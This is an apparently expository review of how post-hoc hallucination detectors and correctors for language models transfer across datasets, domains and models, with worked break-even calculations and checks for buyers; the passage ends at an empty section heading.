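# How far post-hoc output correction methods for language models generalise across datasets and domains

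## What post-hoc correction is and when it can help

Post-hoc correction means changing, blocking or deleting a language model's output after the model has generated it, without retraining the model. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right. A statement that is false, or that has no support in the source it should rest on, is called a hallucination. A corrector is the whole system that finds such statements and produces the final text. Within it, a detector judges whether an output or a single claim is wrong, and a reviser rewrites the text that the detector has flagged. A detector that checks against evidence is called a verifier.

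The appeal of post-hoc correction is mostly practical. A hospital or law firm that rents a model over the internet usually cannot retrain it, but it can add a step that checks the model's output before anyone reads it. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes post-hoc correction as an external layer for this situation. Developers build many correctors for general question answering, where answers are short and most disputes can be settled using public reference works, and then offer them for medicine, law or finance. Each of these is a domain, a field with its own sources, rules and typical errors. Dataset shift is any difference between the data used to build or tune a method and the data it is later used on, and a move to a new domain tends to bring several such differences at once.

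What counts as an error also depends on the task. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, opens with an example that pairs a passage naming the previous holder of an office with a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name is faithful to the passage but out of date. A newer name may be correct, but the passage does not support it. A corrector for summaries of patient records has to enforce faithfulness to the record, whereas one for questions about current drug doses has to enforce factual correctness. A good test score on one of these tasks is weak evidence of performance on the other.

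### One medical answer, step by step

Suppose a patient with weak kidneys asks a chatbot about metformin, a common diabetes drug, and gets this reply: "Metformin lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes. You must not take it if your eGFR is below 45. If your eGFR is between 30 and 60, stop taking it before any scan that uses iodinated contrast dye." The reply's second sentence is wrong. The eGFR is an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood.

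The corrector begins by splitting the reply into atomic claims, short statements that carry one fact each. A careless splitter reduces the third sentence to "stop taking metformin before a scan", which the drug's labelling does not require of most patients with healthy kidneys. The detector may then flag a sentence that was originally right. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested FActScore, a widely used splitter whose worked examples come from biographies, on medical replies. They labelled the claims from three chatbot answers by hand and judged only 14 of FActScore's 75 claims valid (18.7%), compared with 28 of 39 (71.8%) from their own splitter, which had instructions and examples written for medicine. Three answers are very few, and the team was grading its own tool. Still, the faults they list, such as lost conditions and remarks about the patient that no reference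 work could settle, seldom arise with biographies. *MedSNIP* (2026) favours checking a longer snippet that keeps a clinical claim together with its context.

Next the detector scores each claim and flags those past a threshold, such as the claim about 45. The corrector then fetches evidence, though a verifier has to do this earlier because it needs the evidence to judge the claim. The right evidence here is a safety notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2016), which rules out metformin below an eGFR of 30 and advises against starting it between 30 and 45. Evidence can also go out of date. Earlier labelling used blood creatinine to assess kidney function, and the FDA changed the measure to eGFR. A corrector whose library still holds an old label would find no support for a correct eGFR threshold and might replace it with a wrong one.

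After getting the evidence, the reviser rewrites or deletes the claim. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026) gives a typical instruction for this step, which is to correct a flagged claim that contradicts the input, keep one that the input directly supports, remove one that cannot be verified, and leave unflagged claims alone apart from small edits for coherence. The edit can be as small as one in *FastDC* (2026), which changes a museum's opening year from 1997 to 1998 based on the evidence and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. In the metformin reply, the reviser changes "below 45" to "below 30" and adds a clause about not starting the drug between 30 and 45. If the reviser deleted the claim instead, every remaining statement would be true, but the reply would no longer answer the patient's question.

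Finally, the corrector accepts or rejects the new version. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026), for instance, keeps a revision only if a larger share of its claims has support. This check helps catch clumsy rewriting but offers little protection against a bad source, because a revision based on an old label will pass when checked against that same label.

This kind of harm is called correction damage. It covers every case in which the corrector makes correct text wrong, removes correct text, or adds a new error.

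### The main kinds of corrector

Some products stop at detection and leave the decision to a person. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, sort detectors by the signal they use: retrieved evidence, the model's own uncertainty, numerical representations of the text, labelled examples, or agreement between repeated answers. Detectors that use retrieval are very sensitive to the quality of the documents they search, and those that use uncertainty often miss errors the model makes with confidence.

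Evidence-based revisers use evidence to rewrite the model's output. RARR, an approach often copied in later systems, searches for evidence on the model's claims and minimally edits those the evidence doesn't support. Trained revisers learn to correct text from examples of faulty text paired with corrected versions.

In self-correction, the model that wrote an answer also corrects it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, calls this intrinsic when the model receives no new external evidence. There is evidence that models tend to miss their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them who had written each answer. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judging model had written it.

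Guardrail models are classifiers that label inputs or outputs as breaking a safety or conduct policy, so that the system can block them. They deal with what a chatbot may say, regardless of whether it is true. For example, a bank might use one to stop its assistant from recommending particular shares, even if the recommendation is good.

Filters with statistical guarantees score each claim and remove those below a threshold. They use labelled examples, called a calibration set, to choose a threshold that limits how often errors get through on average. Huang notes that this guarantee does not ensure an informative answer. The guarantee also depends on the calibration examples resembling the cases the filter is later used on.

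### Recall, precision and AUROC

A detector's recall is the share of wrong claims that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong. A detector that flags every claim has perfect recall, and its precision equals the initial error rate, the share of claims that were wrong before correction.

Both numbers depend on the threshold. AUROC avoids this by measuring the probability that the detector scores a random wrong item above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in use because it doesn't account for how common errors are, which strongly affects precision. It also doesn't show whether an old threshold still suits new data. If every score on the new data is slightly higher, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but the detector can flag much more text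 at the old threshold.

### Three things that "generalise" can mean

A claim that a corrector generalises may mean only that it works on a new dataset of the same task, and even that is not guaranteed. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) trained detectors on each of four sets of medical questions and tested every detector on all four. For BioMistral-7B, a medical language model, the detector trained on MedMCQA had an AUROC of 0.722 on that set but 0.491, about chance, on the labelled part of PubMedQA. A detector trained on the MedQA exam questions did better on PubMedQA's artificial part (0.774) than on MedQA itself (0.661). Some test sets are easier than others, so a good score on new data may reflect the data more than the detector.

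A larger claim is that the method works in a new professional domain. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained hallucination detectors on the activity of small sets of neurons inside five models, using data from general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Mean AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Part of that drop may come from differences in task rather than domain, since the finance task is to classify the sentiment of a phrase and the code task is to judge whether a program is vulnerable. A drop across domains is believable, but its size is hard to carry over to, say, a question-answering system moving from encyclopaedia facts to case law.

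The claim may instead be that the method works on the outputs of a different model. Two similar-sounding experiments on this gave opposite results. *CHORD* (2026) applied detectors trained on one model's internal states to those of another, and AUROC dropped close to chance among three models of about eight billion parameters each. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) kept each detector on its own model and gave that model text written by other models. Scores typically stayed within 0.02 to 0.04 of the original. The results probably differ because models encode information differently internally, even though they all write English. A buyer who expects to change models should therefore ask whether the detector uses the text or the internal states of the model that wrote it.

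Success in one of these senses does not guarantee success in the others. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector trained on mathematics solutions from GPT-4o-mini. It still worked on mathematics from other models, but its results on code suggested that it needed broader training data. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) tested the shifts separately and together. When only the model changed, its detector beat a simple baseline, the new model's own confidence, in 17 of 18 cases. When the dataset changed too, it did not reliably beat that baseline. Moving a corrector from a trivia benchmark to a law firm will usually change the dataset, the domain and the model at once.

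### The net change from correction

None of these scores is enough to tell whether correction helps. That requires counting the wrong claims that the corrector repairs and the correct claims that it damages. Let e be the initial error rate, d the share of wrong claims that the detector flags (its recall), and r the share of those flagged claims that the reviser repairs. Let f be the share of correct claims that the detector flags by mistake, and h the share of those flagged claims that the reviser damages.

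Out of all claims, a fraction e starts out wrong. Of these the corrector flags d and repairs r, so e·d·r of all claims go from wrong to right. The remaining fraction, 1 − e, starts out right, and (1 − e)·f·h of all claims go from right to wrong. Nothing else changes the count, so:

net change in the share of correct claims = e·d·r − (1 − e)·f·h

Setting this to zero and solving for e gives the break-even rate:

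e* = f·h / (d·r + f·h)

Above e* the corrector helps on balance. Below it, the corrector does more damage than repair.

Suppose a fairly good corrector has d = 0.7, r = 0.8, f = 0.1 and h = 0.5. Then d·r is 0.56, f·h is 0.05, and the break-even rate is 0.05/0.61, or about 8%. The table shows what this corrector would do to 1,000 claims at two initial error rates.

| Per 1,000 claims | e = 30% | e = 5% |
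|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start | 300 | 50 |
| Wrong and flagged | 210 | 35 |
| Repaired | 168 | 28 |
| Correct but flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Damaged | 35 | 47.5 |
| Net change in correct claims | +133 (13.3 points) | −19.5 (about −2 points) |
| Share of flags that are right | 75% | 27% |

The corrector has the same recall and false-flag rate in both columns. It helps when the original error rate is 30%, but at 5% nearly three in four flags are false alarms, and correction makes the text worse.

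Several groups published versions of this identity in 2026. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) states it in nearly the form above and checks it against a real corrector for molecular formulas. With an initial error rate of 22%, recall of 0.82 and a repair rate of 0.97, the identity predicts that 4.5% of formulas will still be wrong, and the observed figure was 4%. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) merges d·r into a single correction rate and f·h into a single corruption rate, which is convenient when there is no record of which claims the detector flagged.

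Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, rearrange the identity to show that correction produces a net gain only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)·h/(e·r). The corrector in the table has a d/f of 7, which is enough at a 30% error rate, where it needs about 1.5, but not at 5%, where it needs almost 12. An AUROC above 0.5 is therefore not enough to ensure a gain. A stricter threshold can often raise d/f, but the detector then catches so few errors that the gain approaches zero. Chen and colleagues therefore call a corrector worthwhile only if some threshold yields a gain of at least one percentage point.

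The identity applies only to a fixed list of claims scored before and after correction, so it does not count false sentences that the reviser adds. Deleting a correct claim is plainly damage, but deleting a wrong claim removes the error without repairing it, so the evaluator must decide beforehand how to score that case.

A higher share of correct claims does not guarantee better answers. Polat and colleagues tested their corrector on 52 tasks whose final answer depended on a checkable fact, such as working out a molar mass from a formula. Accuracy went from 83% to 80%, a difference within chance. The corrector did not improve accuracy because it did not check the arithmetic that followed the formula. When they added a check on the final quantity, accuracy rose to 90%.

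The identity also counts repairs and damage equally, though they may not matter equally in a clinic. Zhang suggests multiplying the damage term by a weight. With a weight of 5, the break-even error rate of the corrector above rises from 8% to 31%, and its 13.3-point gain at a 30% error rate becomes a small loss.

### The same corrector in different hands

An unchanged corrector can help in one domain and harm in another. Polat and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence of this. They moved their chemistry corrector to two other fields, keeping its core fixed and changing only the layer that connects it to the data. On the half-lives of isotopes, accuracy across four models rose from 81% to 91%, with most of the gain on the rarest isotopes (44% to 76%). On physical constants, the models were already 95% accurate and the overall gain was negligible. The two strongest models started with every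 constant correct and fell to 97.1% and 94.3%. These losses were too small to be statistically significant, but they were caused by a reference value that followed an outdated convention, much like the old metformin label. Replacing that value removed the harm to those two models.

A high error rate does not guarantee a gain from correction, because d varies with the material. In the same experiments, recall ranged from 0.19 to 0.94 depending on the kind of claim. Qwen3-235B got 59% of its formation energies wrong, and the corrector caught none of the 57 errors it could have caught. Claude Haiku 4.5 got half its molecular formulas wrong, but correction did not help because the model wrote subscripts in characters that the software could not read. Values of d and f from a published benchmark are therefore only guesses when used in the formula for a new domain.

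Two results from Zhang show how the effect of self-correction depends on a model's initial accuracy. Asked to reconsider its answers to school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. Llama-3.1-70B, on yes-or-no reading questions, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5% of its right ones. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points and the larger one's fell by 1.1, because the smaller model began with 17% of its answers right and the larger with 89%. Part of the gain, but not the loss, may come from how the answers were read. Chen and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement in such experiments came from answers that software could not read the first time but could read the second.

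A better underlying model therefore raises the standard that a corrector must meet. According to Reitich, the correction rate must be three times the corruption rate to break even when 75% of outputs are initially right, and nineteen times when 95% are.

That calculation holds the corrector's rates fixed, but there is good reason to think they get worse as the model improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's solutions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models tend to follow an early mistake through consistently, whereas weak ones contradict themselves and make surface slips. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports the same tendency with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges. If recall in the worked example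 fell from 0.68 to 0.17 and nothing else changed, the break-even rate would rise from about 8% to about 27%, while the model's own error rate was falling. The judges assessed whole solutions to mathematics problems, not medical claims, so these figures are only a guide to how large the effect could be.

Whether the repair rate also falls seems to depend on the source of the correction. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and proposes that the errors a strong model still makes are deeper. It compared only a handful of models, so this is more a hypothesis than a finding. When Polat and colleagues gave the model the correct value from a database, repair succeeded 80 to 97% of the time for every type of claim tested. A corrector with a trustworthy source can probably keep r high as models improve,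 but it will be difficult to find the few remaining errors without changing correct text.

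## Detecting errors: which detectors still work on new data

The break-even calculation uses a fixed recall and false-flag rate for the detector, but both can change on new data. How much they change depends largely on what the detector measures.

### What the main detectors measure

A probe measures activity inside a language model. For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers, with labelled right and wrong answers as examples. The usual form is logistic regression:

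p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Probes take little extra compute because the model already computes h. A probe works in a new domain only if the pattern that w picks out also accompanies errors there, and training does not ensure this. If the wrong answers in the training data are longer than the right ones, the probe can score well by measuring length. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites a case of this kind, in which the accuracy of SAPLMA, a well-known probe, fell to chance when experimenters negated the test sentences.

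A consistency detector samples several answers to the same question and measures how far they agree. One version, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and computes

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers five times when asked for the eGFR below which a patient must not take metformin. If all five answers are 30, H is 0. If four are 30 and one is 45, H is 0.50, and if all five differ, it is 1.61. This method needs no training, but it works in a new domain only if the model's errors there are unstable. A model that absorbed an outdated drug label may give the same wrong answer five times, and H is then 0.

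A verifier usually relies on an entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one text follows from another. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested a version that retrieves five passages for each claim, multiplies each passage's entailment probability by its relevance score, keeps the highest product for each claim and averages these over the claims. Verifiers don't require errors in the new domain to resemble errors in the old one, which is a good reason to expect them to transfer better than probes. However, they need a library that covers the new domain, a search that finds the right passage, and an entailment model that works on professional writing.

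Access to the model also limits the choice of detector. A law firm that uses a model through an API normally can't see the activations that a probe needs. It can use a consistency detector or a verifier, or run a second, open model over the finished text and probe that model's activations.

### How pooled results can mislead

Much of the optimism about probes is based on test scores that combine several tasks. RAGTruth, a popular test set, contains almost 18,000 answers from six models, with human annotations of the unsupported parts. The models answered everyday questions from supplied passages, summarised news, and described businesses from structured records. One description says a restaurant has free WiFi, although its record lists no WiFi.

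ReDeEP was the leading detector on RAGTruth. It measures how much the model attends to the supplied text, and how strongly the layers thought to hold its learned knowledge change its predictions. On answers from Llama-2 7B, a small open model, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.73 or 0.75, depending on the version.

Dubanowska and colleagues noticed that error rates differed greatly between tasks. Annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2 7B's business descriptions, 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. The team therefore wrote a rule that flags every business description and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.71 for another trained probe. For Llama-2 13B, the rule had an AUROC of 0.81 and ReDeEP 0.82.

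The table shows the results when the tasks are separated. Its error rates are for the test portion and differ somewhat from those for the whole dataset.

| Llama-2 7B on RAGTruth | Business descriptions | Questions | Summaries | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 82% | 35% | 34% | 50% |
| AUROC, task-type rule | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| AUROC, ReDeEP (token version) | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
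| AUROC, logistic regression on activations | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

All three methods score higher on the combined data than on any single task because AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, including answers from different tasks. In the test portion, 73% of these pairs mix tasks. A detector can often rank them correctly just by recognising the task, since 123 of the 150 descriptions are wrong, compared with 52 of the 150 answers to questions and 51 of the 150 summaries.

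In 48% of pairs, the wrong answer is a business description and the right one is not, so the rule ranks the pair correctly. In 5%, the reverse holds and the rule ranks the pair wrongly. The remaining 47% are ties, which count half, so the rule's overall score is 0.48 + 0.47/2, or about 0.71. However, the rule treats all business descriptions alike, so it cannot tell right answers from wrong ones among them.

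ReDeEP could be recognising the task rather than detecting errors, although these results do not prove it. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a probe to tell from the activations whether a prompt contained a structured record, and it was right every time, so the information needed for this shortcut is available. ReDeEP's score of 0.40 on the descriptions is worse than chance, which also makes it hard to credit its combined score to error detection. The logistic regression has some ability to detect errors within each task, but much less than its combined score of 0.80 suggests. RAGTruth itself reported results by task, so the fault is not in the dataset.

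### Moving a detector from RAGTruth to SQuAD

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested transfer directly, using SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models answered the questions, and Llama-3 70B compared their answers with reference answers. For Llama-2 7B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.69 on SQuAD when trained on SQuAD and 0.51 when trained on RAGTruth. Two other classifiers trained on the model's internal states scored 0.48 and 0.50, and SAPLMA scored 0.55. Detectors trained on SQuAD and tested on RAGTruth did no better, at 0.45 to 0.50.

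ReDeEP also scored only 0.52 on SQuAD after tuning on RAGTruth, but it scored the same after tuning on SQuAD itself, so the low score is poor evidence about transfer. The evidence from a third dataset, Dolly, is clearer. For Llama-3 8B, ReDeEP's AUROC on Dolly was 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50 with settings chosen on RAGTruth. Even a method like ReDeEP, which does not learn from labelled examples the way a probe does, can therefore depend heavily on the data used to tune it.

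The definition of an error changed along with the data. RAGTruth's annotators looked for any unsupported passage in a fairly long answer, whereas the SQuAD labels record whether a short answer matches the reference. That difference may explain some of the drop, but it can't explain all of it, because transfer was also poor between RAGTruth's own tasks, which share one labelling scheme. A logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. Dubanowska and colleagues leave open the possibility that some method or pair of datasets would do better.

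### Does the domain matter, or the format?

The drop that Vaddi and Vaddi found between domains, from 0.783 to 0.563, fits this pattern. They read it as evidence that models hallucinate through different neurons in different domains. Their design can't establish that, because the task changes along with the domain, and not only in finance and code. For general knowledge, the model answers open trivia questions; for law, it chooses the correct holding of a case from a list; for science, it answers multiple-choice school questions; and for moral judgement, it decides whether an act is wrong.

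The study also counts every wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the model hasn't invented anything, such as when it labels a neutral sentence about company earnings as positive. The experiment therefore tests whether signs of error carry over between six quite different tasks, a harder test than moving a fact-checker from trivia to law.

Detectors barely worked on the code task even when they were trained on that domain, with a mean AUROC of 0.585. Excluding this task slightly widens the gap between within-domain and cross-domain performance. Over the other five datasets in the published table, the mean AUROC is 0.82 within a domain and 0.59 across domains.

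The best transfer was between law and science, at 0.698 in one direction and 0.722 in the other. With Mistral-7B, one of the five models, the scores were 0.873 and 0.845. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields involve structured reasoning. A simpler explanation is that both datasets are multiple choice. The results can't separate the two explanations, but if the simpler one is right, the detectors may not transfer as well to a buyer's system that writes paragraphs.

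Some transfers were much worse than chance. For the model Nemotron-4B, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement, so it usually gave right answers higher risk scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign of conflicting mechanisms, but a bias towards one answer could also explain it. Both tasks have two possible answers. If a model answers "yes" too often on one task, a detector could learn to flag "yes" answers and then fail badly on a task where most mistakes are "no". Small samples may also contribute, since some test sets had as few as 26 examples.

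Two findings give more direct evidence against reading much into which neurons a detector selects. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a detector on the same data with a different random seed, on average fewer than half of the neurons selected in either run were selected in both. *Readable but Not Controllable* found that a few hundred randomly picked neurons detected medical errors about as well as the same number of carefully selected ones. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, so two detectors can use different ones and still measure the same thing. This makes the claim that each field of knowledge has separate mechanisms much less secure than the practical warning about transfer, which does not depend on it.

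### Four medical datasets

Separating the effects of domain and format requires holding one of them constant. The medical transfer tables in *Readable but Not Controllable* nearly hold domain constant, because all four datasets are medical. MedMCQA and MedQA contain multiple-choice exam questions. The two parts of PubMedQA, one labelled by experts and one generated automatically, contain questions about biomedical research. The table covers detectors trained on MedMCQA. Its last two columns compare the study's headline AUROC with the AUROC of a rule that ranks answers only by their dataset's error rate.

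| Model | MedMCQA, same dataset | Moved to MedQA | Moved to PubMedQA, expert-labelled | Headline | Dataset-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.722 | 0.614 | 0.491 | 0.808 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.612 | 0.511 | 0.502 | 0.796 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.600 | 0.492 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.859 | 0.762 | 0.630 | 0.863 | 0.67 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, detectors transferred fairly well between the two sets of exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. The one trained on MedQA even did better on MedMCQA (0.821) than on MedQA (0.785). Detectors also transferred well from the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA to the generated part (0.903), but much less well between the exams and the expert-labelled part (0.54 to 0.63 across both directions). A shared domain was clearly not enough for good transfer, though a shared format seems to have helped.

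A similar format was not enough for detectors to transfer either. The detectors for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA performed close to chance when transferred between the two exam sets, at 0.47 to 0.53. They were weak even on their own datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.6, so they had little predictive ability to transfer.

The headline AUROCs appear to pool all four datasets, since the error rates reported beside them match the pooled data. Error rates differ widely between datasets, so a detector can score well on pooled data just by recognising which dataset a question comes from. PMC-LLaMA was wrong on 75% of MedQA questions and 7% of the generated PubMedQA questions, and its detector's AUROC of 0.767 is barely above the 0.76 that the dataset's name alone would give. The detector for Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.863, against 0.67 from the name alone, and its high scores within individual datasets confirm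 that it finds real errors. The headline AUROCs therefore greatly understate the difference between the two detectors.

### When error rates run from 2.5% to 93%

Cherif compared six detectors on 600 answers from four very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters), whose error rates showed extreme differences between datasets. Three detectors rely on repeated samples or the model's own rating of its answer, and the other three use a judge model, an entailment model or retrieval. The models were wrong on 93% of questions from TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions), 74% from Natural Questions (web searches) and 2.5% from ARC-Challenge (school science).

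With such differences, a rule that ranks answers by dataset alone would have an AUROC of about 0.91 on the combined data. The best detector, in which the model rates its own claims, reached 0.688. On the separate datasets, it scored 0.71 on TruthfulQA, 0.56 on Natural Questions and 0.72 on ARC-Challenge. The self-consistency detector did best on ARC-Challenge, at 0.932, but the models made only five errors in 200 answers there, so one more or one fewer could change that figure noticeably.

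On the combined data, three detectors, including semantic entropy, tended to rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. The small models tended to agree on the same popular misconception when they were wrong and to phrase right answers in varied ways. Cherif reversed all three detectors' scores before reporting results, which is reasonable for studying them but requires knowing the correct labels. Without labels, someone using a detector in a new setting can't tell that a high score now means a safer answer.

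The retrieval-based verifier scored nearly every answer at about 0.94, whether right or wrong, and its AUROC was close to chance. Access to documents helps little if the search or entailment step fails to connect them to the claim.

Cherif also chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, scoring the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. Thresholds from TruthfulQA gave a mean F1 of 0.82 on Natural Questions and 0.06 on ARC-Challenge. Flagging every answer in Natural Questions would give an F1 of 0.85, so the 0.82 doesn't show that the thresholds transferred. F1 depends too much on the initial error rate to be a reliable test of transfer.

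### Detectors that did carry over

Some of the contrary evidence is strong. Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, describe CHECK, a system that combines a verifier with a classifier that needs no database. The classifier runs an answer through five language models and records the probability each assigns to every token, how widely each spreads its predictions, and how much the models disagree. Its AUROC was 0.95 on answers about clinical trials and 0.96 on a separate dataset about medical disorders.

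Both figures probably overstate how well the classifier would detect ordinary errors. To build the clinical-trial data, the team had Llama-3.3 70B answer 15 questions about each of 100 trials. When the prompt included a summary of the trial, 97% of the answers were factual, and when it gave only the trial's title, 31% were hallucinations. The classifier was trained on answers to both kinds of prompt, so most of the factual answers came from prompts with a summary and most of the errors from prompts without one. As with RAGTruth, a classifier could do well by recognising the circumstances in which the model wrote the answer. The team also split the answers into training and test sets at random, so answers about the same trial could appear in both.

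That shortcut can't explain the result on disorders, because GPT-4o wrote both the true and the false paragraphs there. The test is still flawed because the errors were deliberate, and a model asked to falsify a paragraph may well produce statements to which other models assign low probability. A natural error was probable enough for the model to generate it, and other models trained on similar text may share it. The same team also used deliberate falsification on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Those errors were evidently easy to spot, since asking GPT-4o five times whether each text contained a hallucination and taking the majority answer was right 96.2% of the time, compared with 98.4% for CHECK.

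GPT-4o's own mistakes on medical exam questions provide more convincing evidence. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues sorted its answers by CHECK's risk score and found that accuracy was above 96% in the 30% of answers with the lowest scores and between 70% and 87% in the 40% with the highest. This supports using CHECK to decide which answers need a second look, but it doesn't show how well a classifier fitted to one medical task would detect a model's own mistakes in another.

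*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* gives stronger evidence of transfer. It trained probes to detect only invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude, using web search, labelled such details in long answers on many topics, including biographies and court cases. The best probes for Llama-3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.905 on the kind of prompt used in training and 0.906 on medical prompts from HealthBench, which were not used in training. Semantic entropy scored only 0.604 on the medical prompts. The probes also reached 0.875 on mathematics problems, where the error is often a faulty step rather than an invented detail.

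The same automatic labelling produced both the training labels and the medical test labels, so they share its mistakes. In a check with planted errors, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of unchanged details. It may also miss a false relationship between real things, such as a real drug paired with the wrong real disease. At a false-flag rate of 10%, the best probes caught only about 70% of the invented details in long answers, which the paper describes as insufficient for high-stakes use.

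Probes generalised better from long answers to short ones than the other way round. On short trivia answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 AUROC below those trained on short answers, but on long answers, the probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 below those trained on long ones. This is a problem because many detectors are trained on short questions, which are much cheaper to label. For a hospital checking discharge letters, a detector trained on long documents is a better choice than one trained on short answers, even if the documents are not medical.

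### Changing the language model

The entity probes worked on text from other models because each probe still ran on the model it was trained on. That model must therefore process everything the new model writes, so the check no longer takes almost no extra computation. It may also be less reliable on text from stronger models, since all the entity probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model lacks the knowledge needed to distinguish an unfamiliar fact from an invented one.

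*CHORD* adapts a detector to work on another model's activations, where ordinary probes fail. It relies mostly on relationships between activations, such as how much they differ between tokens or layers, rather than on the meaning of individual values. It trains on several models at once, holding one back at each step to reward patterns that carry over between models. On model families absent from training, CHORD had a mean AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.50 to 0.52 for ordinary probes and 0.72 for the best method that needs no training. It ranked first in all 56 combinations of model and dataset.

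In another experiment, the model stayed the same, and each detector was trained on six datasets and tested on a seventh. The tasks included trivia, mathematics and code. Ordinary trained detectors scored 0.64 to 0.68, well above the near-chance results for transfer between RAGTruth and SQuAD. Training on varied data may explain the difference, though the datasets and models also differed. These detectors did worse than the method that needs no training, which scored 0.72, and CHORD, which scored 0.78. No experiment in the paper changed both the model and the dataset at once.

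### What the better results have in common

Access to evidence probably matters most, either when the detector runs or when someone labels its training data. The entity probes learned from labels based on web searches. Polat and colleagues' chemistry corrector was adapted to isotopes with its core unchanged because isotopes also have a reference table. Retrieval failed in HalluScan, which shows that a source has to be usable as well as available. The search is therefore worth testing separately, by checking how often it returns a passage that confirms or refutes the claim.

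Detectors also seem to transfer better when the error is narrowly defined. An invented citation is much the same in medicine as in law, whereas "any wrong answer" covers misread sentiment, faulty arithmetic and wrongly recalled facts, and there is little reason to expect these to share one pattern of activations. A similar format helped in the medical tables and may explain the link between law and science. Both points suggest buying a detector for a specified error in a specified kind of document, and being sceptical of one sold as a general hallucination detector.

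Synthetic errors can show whether a detector catches anything at all, but they can also raise its test score without making it more useful. A buyer who sees an AUROC of 0.95 should ask where the errors came from and whether anyone has repeated the test on errors that arose naturally in a model's output.

Nearly all the probe experiments used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest model had 70 billion. They provide little evidence about how well probes work on the strongest current models.

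### Checks to run before buying

The cheapest check is to compare the detector with a trivial rule. Suppose a law firm has labelled 100 answers about case law, of which 40 are wrong, and 100 contract summaries, of which 10 are wrong. A rule that flags every case-law answer catches 80% of the wrong answers and flags 40% of the right ones. For a rule with only two possible scores,

AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers flagged − share of right answers flagged)

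which here is ½ + ½ × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.70. If the vendor reports 0.72 on the combined data, the detector may have learned little more than the difference between case law and contracts. The firm should try the same thing with answer length, because Dubanowska and colleagues note that uncertainty scores tend to vary with length. They also recommend comparing any elaborate probe with plain logistic regression on the activations, which matched or beat ReDeEP in many of their tests.

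The firm should then ask for separate results on each task, with the number of wrong answers behind each figure. An AUROC based on five errors, like the one for ARC-Challenge, is too uncertain to support a purchase. The firm should also check the direction of the scores on each task, because a detector that ranks answers backwards on one task can still score reasonably well overall.

The most informative check is to train or tune the detector on one dataset and test it on another that resembles the firm's own work. Every choice must be made on the first dataset, including which layer a probe reads, the threshold, and whether a high score indicates an error. This also applies to methods advertised as needing no training, as ReDeEP's results on Dolly show. If possible, the firm should also test the detector on two more datasets, one from the first dataset's domain but in a different format,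 and one in the same format but from a different domain. If performance drops on only one of them, that would suggest which kind of change the detector can't handle, and so which examples the firm needs to label.

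## Rewriting flagged text: trained and evidence-based revisers

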